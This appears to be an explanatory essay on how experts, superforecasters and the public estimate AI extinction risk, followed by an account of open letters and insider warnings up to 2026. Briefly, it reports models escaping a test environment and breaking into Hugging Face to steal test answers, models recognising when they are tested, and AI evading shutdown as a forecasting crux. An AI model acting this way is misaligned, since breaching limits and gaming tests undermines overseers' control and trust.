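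Every participant had to estimate the chance of extinction, and of a catastrophe, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. They also answered a random selection from 45 questions about the nearer future, such as how much money companies would spend on the largest AI experiment.

No organiser can pay a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, so the institute rewarded things it could observe. Participants voted for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The institute also paid bonuses to people who both argued persuasively and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had recommended scoring people on such predictions because feedback about the real outcome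 comes too slowly.

These were the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. In the AI and nuclear war rows, "experts" means specialists in the row's field.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
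| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about the risk of extinction from natural causes, for which astronomers and geologists have records. This agreement counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might simply exaggerate every small probability. On AI and nuclear war, where the forecasters had to rely on judgement, the experts' figures for extinction were seven or eight times as high as the other group's.

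The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers who commented on the institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, noted that in the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Specialists who already worried about extinction may have been the most willing to spend months discussing it. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear threats, so part of the disagreement probably reflects how fragile people think the world is.

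### Why months of argument changed so little

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times. Karger put little weight even on this change, because news during those months could have caused it. Drop-outs may also have contributed, since the median could fall without anybody changing their mind if the more worried experts were more likely to leave.

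Some participants blamed the format. They knew their teammates mostly as anonymous usernames and argued in written comments. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback. By then he had forgotten his reasoning. Some exchanges also stalled over whose opinion counted as evidence. An expert would cite Toby Ord's estimate, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's belief.

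In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer the psychological explanation that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others would be.

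The evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits an innocent one, since someone who expects AI to improve exponentially could reasonably forecast little change at first and enormous change later. Karger made a similar point in the interview, saying that a flat line and the beginning of an exponential curve are very hard to tell apart.

The institute tested whether better discussion would reduce disagreement. It brought together 22 people in two groups, whose typical estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%, and had them study the subject for perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. Karger thought that by the end they understood one another's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed. The tournament's clumsy format is therefore a weak explanation for its result.

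The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, by asking participants how they would revise their estimates if various things happened by 2030. The expected effect of answering the best of these questions was to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

One crux was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they saw only a 1% chance of it. If their beliefs were consistent, the other 99% of cases had to leave them at about 0.09%:

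0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

The event would have been very persuasive, but the sceptics were almost sure that they would never have to respond to it.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Very bad outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the world's population together with a large fall in well-being. Even so, the sceptics were not dismissing the long-run danger, despite their estimate of 0.1% by 2100.

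### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey can reach far more specialists than a tournament, though it gives them no chance to argue. AI Impacts, a research project, repeatedly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked each participant one of three similar questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a broader event than the extinction the tournament's participants forecast.

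| What the respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Human extinction caused by losing control of AI is a special case of human extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but groups this large should not differ so much by chance. A similar gap appeared in 2022, with medians of 5% and 10%. Describing one way extinction might happen probably made it easier to imagine.

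The time limit in the third question did not change the median and barely changed the mean. Either the respondents thought nearly all the danger lay in the next century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

### Median and mean

The mean in these surveys is two or three times the median because the answers are lopsided. A probability cannot be less than zero, so people who think extinction very unlikely crowd together at the bottom, while a minority of very worried people are spread out far above them. Ten invented answers, in per cent, show the effect:

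0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70

The median of the ten answers, halfway between the fifth and sixth, is 5%. The mean is 16.4%. The two highest answers make up almost three-quarters of the sum, and without them the mean would be 5.5%. If the highest answer were 99% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

Neither the median nor the mean reflects disagreement among people who think extinction is very unlikely. If one of the people who answered 1% had instead answered one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower, the median would not change and the mean would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. Such disagreements were common in the tournament, where the lowest superforecaster estimates differed by many powers of ten and some were exactly zero.

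The median fairly describes a typical respondent's estimate. There is a stronger case for using the mean to make a decision, because an official who trusted every respondent equally would arrive at it. But few officials would give equal weight to an estimate of 70% and one of 1% without asking for the reasons.

Multiplying medians can also mislead. Beard and colleagues warn that if you multiply a group's median probability that superintelligence arrives by its median probability of extinction if it does, the result can be very different from the group's median for extinction overall. Suppose three experts put the probability of arrival at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability of extinction after it at 1%, 50% and 90%. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But the experts' overall estimates are 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

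Campaigners have tended to quote the higher figures. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* that half of the more than 700 researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The 10% figure was the median answer to a question about loss of control, which only 162 people answered. The median answer to the general question, which 149 people answered, was 5%. People in online debates also cite the mean of 16.2% as the experts' estimate.

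Campaigners can also quote both the median and the mean. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) give the researchers' median of 5% beside the mean, although Soares is president of an institute that argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They also caution against comparing the researchers' answers directly with those of their own audience, who chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

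It is also unclear what kind of expertise the question requires. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI specialists have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. A person can know how to train a neural network without having thought about whether governments would shut down a dangerous one. People who have studied the dangers know the arguments better, but they often chose the subject because they were already worried.

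### Percentages, odds and reference events

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause, both between the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then went back to these people with a list of eight or ten unlikely events and the true probability of each, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

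2% ÷ (1 / 30,000,000) = 600,000

The same group had given an answer 600,000 times smaller, although nobody had told them anything about AI.

The researchers introduced the odds and the list together, so the result does not show how much each mattered. The odds alone could have some effect. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, note earlier findings that a probability feels larger when people read it as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". A person using the first form to express "very unlikely" might therefore choose longer odds. Some readers of the tournament results also suspected that people asked for a percentage think of the range from 1 to 99, where 1% looks like the smallest reasonable answer.

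A follow-up suggests that the list strongly affected people's answers. When the researchers removed its least likely events, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant that extinction caused by AI was about as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, people gave both 2% and 1 in 30 million by translating "very unlikely" into whatever numbers were at hand, rather than by reporting a belief they already held.

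The original 2% estimate was no more reliable. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had earlier asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, though the most common was about 1%.

Officials are also prone to this problem. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at perhaps 15%. She meant to reassure the public, but her estimate was five times as high as that of the AI experts in the tournament.

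By the time of Karger's interview in 2024, nobody had repeated the test on experts or superforecasters. One of the institute's employees, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed a view and the superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than the 600,000-fold one on the public could still be large. If the experts' 3% fell by a factor of 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

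### Ten methods and no winner

Surveys and tournaments are two of ten methods that Beard and colleagues compared in their review, which first appeared in 2020. They rated each on its rigour, on how well it handles uncertainty, on how easily a small research group can use it, and on how useful its results are for policy. No method did well on all four. These are their ratings for five of the ten:

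| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Forecasters weighted by past accuracy | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

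Adapting a large model works for climate change, pandemics and asteroids, where scientists already have models. All the sources on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion, so Beard and colleagues wanted more structured discussion, particularly about AI. Researchers have since moved toward this with the tournament and the MIT study of 24 AI risks, which used the Delphi method.

Methods that use data can also give very different answers. Marc Lipsitch, the critic of bird flu experiments, and Ron Fouchier, a virologist who carried them out, each estimated the chance that such research would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. According to Beard and colleagues, their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

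The probability also depends on how severe an event has to be to count, as Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues in a reply to the review, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020). The tournament supports his point, since the AI experts gave a 12% probability to the death of a tenth of humanity and 3% to the death of everyone.

### What could show that a forecast was right

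Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance, but nobody can check a single forecast of extinction this way, because there is no series of forecasts to compare with outcomes.

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the tournament's two groups would score:

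Experts: 0.03² = 0.0009

Superforecasters: 0.0038² ≈ 0.00001

If AI does not cause extinction, both forecasts will get excellent scores, and the superforecasters' lower forecast will score slightly better. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be alive to calculate the scores. The lower forecast will therefore score better in any comparison anyone can make, even if the higher one was right.

Survival to the end of the century would also be very weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the AI experts'. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%, a ratio of about 1.03. Someone who began the century equally confident in the two estimates would end it only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' estimate.

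Forecasters could instead earn trust on questions whose answers can be checked. In one established method of combining expert judgements, researchers test the experts on such questions and give more weight to those who do well. Beard and colleagues point out that nobody can run this test on extinction itself, and that there is no obvious way to tell how success at short-term questions relates to success at long-term ones. In earlier research, the advantage of superforecasters shrank considerably for events more than 12 months away, while extinction forecasts for 2100 are made nearly 80 years ahead.

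Karger hopes to learn more by asking people about small probabilities that researchers already know, such as a person's yearly chance of dying from lightning or a bee sting. Researchers can ask about these in several ways and see which produces the most accurate answers. That would help separate people's real beliefs from the effects of how the question is asked. But this method tests whether people can handle small numbers, and a person who handles them perfectly may still be wrong about AI.

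Scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts avoids the long wait to see whether the forecasts come true. In the tournament, those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. They may have had better judgement in general, or they may have been closer to the average opinion, which would earn them good scores even if that opinion was wrong.

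### The first results

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions out of 172. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. This table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

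| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI achieves gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters on all four questions. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four failures, so they are not independent. Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

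Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public, but not a simple rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports combining opinions, at least when forecasts can be checked against events and corrected.

The underestimate of AI progress is weaker support for fears of extinction than it appears. A forecast of extinction caused by AI combines the chance that powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then kills everybody. The sceptics in the group of 22 already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, so their 0.1% forecast of extinction implied a chance of about 0.11% that powerful AI would kill everybody if it arrived.

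90% × 0.11% ≈ 0.1%

100% × 0.11% = 0.11%

Even if fast progress made them certain that powerful AI would arrive, their estimate would rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Test scores in mathematics provide little evidence about the second factor, which depends on whether people can control such systems and whether they would deploy ones they could not control.

The sceptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100. If progress is much faster than they thought, some of that danger may come sooner, and governments and engineers will have less time to prepare. A sceptic who was relying on slow technology should therefore become more worried, but one who was relying on good safeguards has less reason to.

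The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about extinction, and found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. The results so far therefore give no good reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

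### Whether to publish the numbers

Karger argues that policymakers already rely on forecasts of extinction, usually without stating them. A legislator deciding whether to hold a hearing on AI risk must judge whether the risk is large enough to matter. Published forecasts let legislators see where they disagree. He compares these forecasts to the inflation forecasts that economists have surveyed since the 1960s, which central banks use even though they are often wrong. Asking the same questions over many years would also show whether opinion is changing.

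Beard and colleagues agree that governments need some numbers, because they must choose which dangers to work on and sometimes accept more of one risk to reduce another. But they object that researchers rely on poor estimates, and that the media and policymakers often prefer one famous person's figure to the combined judgement of a group. Once a number is in print, readers may forget how its author arrived at it, as they did with the 0.1% that the Stern Review had only assumed.

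Experts' concern for their reputations distorts their estimates. Some researchers fear that admitting great uncertainty will make them seem less credible, so they state a precise figure and surround it with vague language. Others avoid the subject. The risk analyst David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, and many said it could never happen. When he asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, all but one accepted that it could happen, but they still did not want him to quote them.

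A critic can go further and say that a median of 0.38% is false precision, because the second digit means nothing when a change in the question can move the answer by several powers of ten. The criticism is correct about the digits. Whether it makes the numbers useless depends on the decision. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme that would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the cost of each life saved would be:

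| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | 24 million | $417 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3 million | about $3,300 |
| 1 in 30 million (public, given odds and examples) | 27 | $375 million |

American regulators would pay more than $10 million to save a life, so the programme is an excellent bargain on either of the first two estimates and a waste of money on the third. The disagreement between experts and superforecasters, which months of argument failed to settle, does not affect this decision. The form of the question could reverse it, and is therefore a better reason than the disagreement to be cautious about the numbers.

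People who disagree about the probability may agree about what to do. Karger suspects that many of the tournament's participants would support the same basic rules for AI companies, such as making them liable for harm, but the tournament was about risks, not policies. He also accepts that officials find it hard to act on a bare number from strangers on the internet, and easier to act on an analyst's account of how a disaster might happen.

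Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports the likelihood of an outcome separately from its confidence in that judgement. An entry for extinction caused by AI by 2100 might then read "probably between 0.1% and 10% according to most people who have studied it, with very low confidence".

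## Expert statements, open letters and insiders' warnings about AI

Most public warnings about AI give no probability, not even a wide range held with low confidence. Their drafters had to decide how much to claim, how much to ask for, and whom they could persuade to sign.

The Future of Life Institute, whose founders include Jaan Tallinn of the Cambridge centre and the physicist Max Tegmark, published two of the best-known joint statements. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a temporary halt to the largest training runs, and a statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence. Between the two, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a fourth statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

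| Text | Claim about the danger | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Profound risks to society and humanity" | Six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, then regulation | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI carries a risk of extinction | Make the risk a global priority | More than 350 at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None stated directly | Ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents | 134,015 by 2026 |
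| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | "Real risk" that progress outruns understanding and control | American support for tools to slow development | 1,134 at launch |

### From a detailed letter to one sentence

The pause letter called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks on AI-made material and public money for safety research.

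The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" named dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the "loss of control of our civilization", mostly as questions, and did not estimate the probability of any of them. An estimate was unnecessary because the letter demanded safety beyond reasonable doubt. This placed the burden of proof on the companies, much as Huw Price had done when he looked for grounds for confidence and found none.

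Early signers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari. On the day the press reported the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented, according to Fortune (2023). The companies continued training AI models. Two days after the press reports, the institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explaining that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

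The Center for AI Safety limited its statement to one 22-word sentence and left out all detail. The sentence, given in full in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it meant the statement to make this easier. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told *The New York Times* that brevity would unite experts who disagreed on specifics.

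The statement united AI researchers and company heads. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

### A comparison in place of a measurement

The statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which gave readers a sense of scale without a number. People can accept that comparison while disagreeing about the probabilities, so both the specialists and the superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament could have signed it. The two groups' estimates differed about eightfold for both AI and nuclear war, but each group rated AI a little over five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity.

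The sentence doesn't specify how the three dangers are alike. A signer might think that AI is as likely as nuclear war to cause a disaster, that the disaster would be as bad, or only that governments should work on all three. Calling a risk a priority is a judgement about what to do, which depends on the cost of precautions as well as on the risk itself. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could reasonably sign, since that amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and so could someone who put it at 50%. The center went further than the signers in its own headline, which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

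Two months later, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by saying that the experts building these systems were "warning of human extinction". Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reports that the hearing then focused on biological weapons, where Amodei could describe specific steps that AI tools already helped with. The extinction statement had helped make the subject respectable, but it contained nothing specific for legislators to discuss. Days before the hearing, companies had made voluntary promises to the White House that included watermarks. These were also among the pause letter's proposals, though they offer no obvious protection against extinction.

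### What a signature commits people to

People who reject a claim in a joint statement are unlikely to sign it, so each added claim can reduce the number of signatures. Suppose 100 researchers consider signing. Ninety think the risk of extinction deserves governments' attention, 50 of those also put the probability of extinction above 5%, and 30 of the 50 also want a pause. A statement that makes all three claims would get 30 signatures, while one that makes only the first would get 90. But readers of the weaker statement can't tell which signers hold the stronger views, and may assume that all 90 are as worried as the most worried signer they have heard of.

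The totals in the table don't follow this pattern, because the organisers recruited differently. The Future of Life Institute let anyone add a name online, whereas the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. The pattern is visible in who signed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the center's one-sentence statement, which required nothing of their companies. None of them appears among the leading signers the institute announced for its proposed ban, although the institute's newsletter lists researchers from their companies as signers.

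The call to ban superintelligence attracted a different coalition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, and Prince Harry. The statement doesn't mention extinction, so people could sign it out of concern for jobs, freedom or human dignity. Politicians can see from the range of signatories that a ban would have supporters in both parties. That range is not evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous, because signatories such as Prince Harry have no special knowledge of the subject.

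The ban would end when there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", but the text doesn't say who would decide whether either condition had been met. It was short enough that people could sign it while disagreeing about the policy it called for. Russell said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer, an academic writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban.

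### Asking for the brakes

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The letter's main concern was the automation of AI research. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, progress might become too fast for people to understand or control.

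The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that slowing down would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that such tools might be necessary because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so each would want neutral proof that the others had slowed too. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

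In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi admires the letter's drafting, despite wanting a blunter text. The drafters used the word "pacing", which avoided older arguments about pauses and shutdowns, and did not spell out the full extent of the danger. People could therefore sign whether they thought the time to slow down was now, in five years or perhaps never. The tools to slow down are worth having even if they may not be needed. But the letter names no event or measurement that would justify using them, so the hardest disagreement, over when to slow down, is still unresolved.

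The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A count that thezvi quotes sets the signatures against staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
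| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |

The shares are a poor measure of opinion. They come from the first day, and the employees counted include people who sell advertising or run the payroll. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been on holiday or feared for their jobs. In a copy of the launch-day list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signers are anonymous, which suggests that many employees were wary even though their chief executives approved. In an earlier letter, reported by TIME, AI company employees had asked their employers to stop making staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. They pointed out that the law protects people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

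### Two posts in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

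Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was narrower than most summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger continued because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

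The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

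Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* later reported over 125 million views. The number of views can exceed the number of people, since one person can see a post several times, and neither figure measures how many believed what they read.

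By Wednesday, members of Congress were responding. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on television that Coxon's posts were highly concerning. The Straits Times reported in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff. But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found little urgency among congressional leaders. The House had four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

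President Trump said on Thursday that he had no concerns about extinction but was worried about losing to China. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that, in the days that followed, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, the leaders of rival companies accepted that development should slow down, and China dismissed American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

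Coxon's resignation probably set off this response, but it can't fully explain it. Hubinger had given a similar warning in a talk in 2022, when he worked for a little-known non-profit, and few people noticed. By 2026 Hubinger had a senior post at one of the world's most valuable companies, and AI agents had recently broken into real companies. Coxon also took advice from people in the AI safety community, and researchers at non-profits that had long warned of catastrophe quickly amplified his posts.

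### What the insiders know

Coxon and Hubinger made different claims. Coxon's was about what his colleagues believe, and he gave a date but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, with a different date. Anyone who combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number would get a 10% chance of extinction by about 2030, which neither man had claimed. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% over the first four:

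1 − 0.9<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 4%

The actual implied risk is probably lower, at least for someone who holds Hubinger's minimum estimate of 10%, because he thinks the danger comes from future systems. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he did not consider current models an extinction threat, and that Coxon told CNN the same. Even so, Hubinger's estimate is far above the norm. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for a whole century, and their question also covered outcomes short of extinction.

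Insiders see models before release, so they have information that outsiders lack. Coxon, for example, described it as routine for models to recognise when somebody is testing them, which had once sounded like science fiction. This access makes insiders good witnesses to what AI can do and how well their employers supervise it, but not good forecasters of whether a future system would want to kill everybody, or be able to, since nobody at Anthropic or elsewhere has seen a superintelligence.

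Marks also wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. If so, senior staff may be more worried because they have better information. But people from the AI safety movement founded Anthropic and would naturally fill its senior posts, so some of its leaders were worried before they had any inside information. A staff survey that recorded when each person joined and what they believed at the time would help separate the two explanations.

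### Whether alarm is good for business

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products seem all-powerful. Critics also accuse the companies of wanting regulation that suits them. Some AI boosters called Coxon's exit part of a coordinated plot to obtain global rules that favour the largest companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic do have commercial interests at stake. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* reports that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that some investors thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. An agreement that slowed every company equally would also keep the leading ones ahead. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign another industry letter that July, in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei instead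 warned about misuse and called for a crackdown on "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on a better model's answers. He denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. A crackdown might well prevent harm, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales, so his support for it is weak evidence of his motives.

The accusation fits Coxon badly. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity by leaving Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and employees must stay six before they own their shares. He still holds shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He could gain from that stake if frightening people raises the value of AI companies, but he was also asking for measures that would be costly to them, including a temporary ban on improving models. He also admitted that he had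 not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if he were inventing a scandal.

His decision to give up his shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it is not evidence of whether AI will cause extinction. Hubinger gave up nothing, but what he wrote would make poor advertising, since few companies about to sell shares would choose to announce that they have no plan for controlling their most important future product.

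Many of the signers had no AI company to promote. Russell and Bengio are academics, and Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the proposed ban. Raising alarm can still bring researchers attention and grants. According to a *Washington Post* report relayed by the Greek site Reporter.gr, a small group of wealthy technology donors has spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a decade on spreading ideas about AI safety through universities, government and the media. But the same report shows that people who already held these ideas founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a wish to sell chatbots cannot explain the earlier worries about extinction.

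Each company's staff can argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first, which may explain why those people went on to build it. The argument may be true, but it is also the most profitable conclusion they could have reached. But they have sometimes acted against their commercial interest. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

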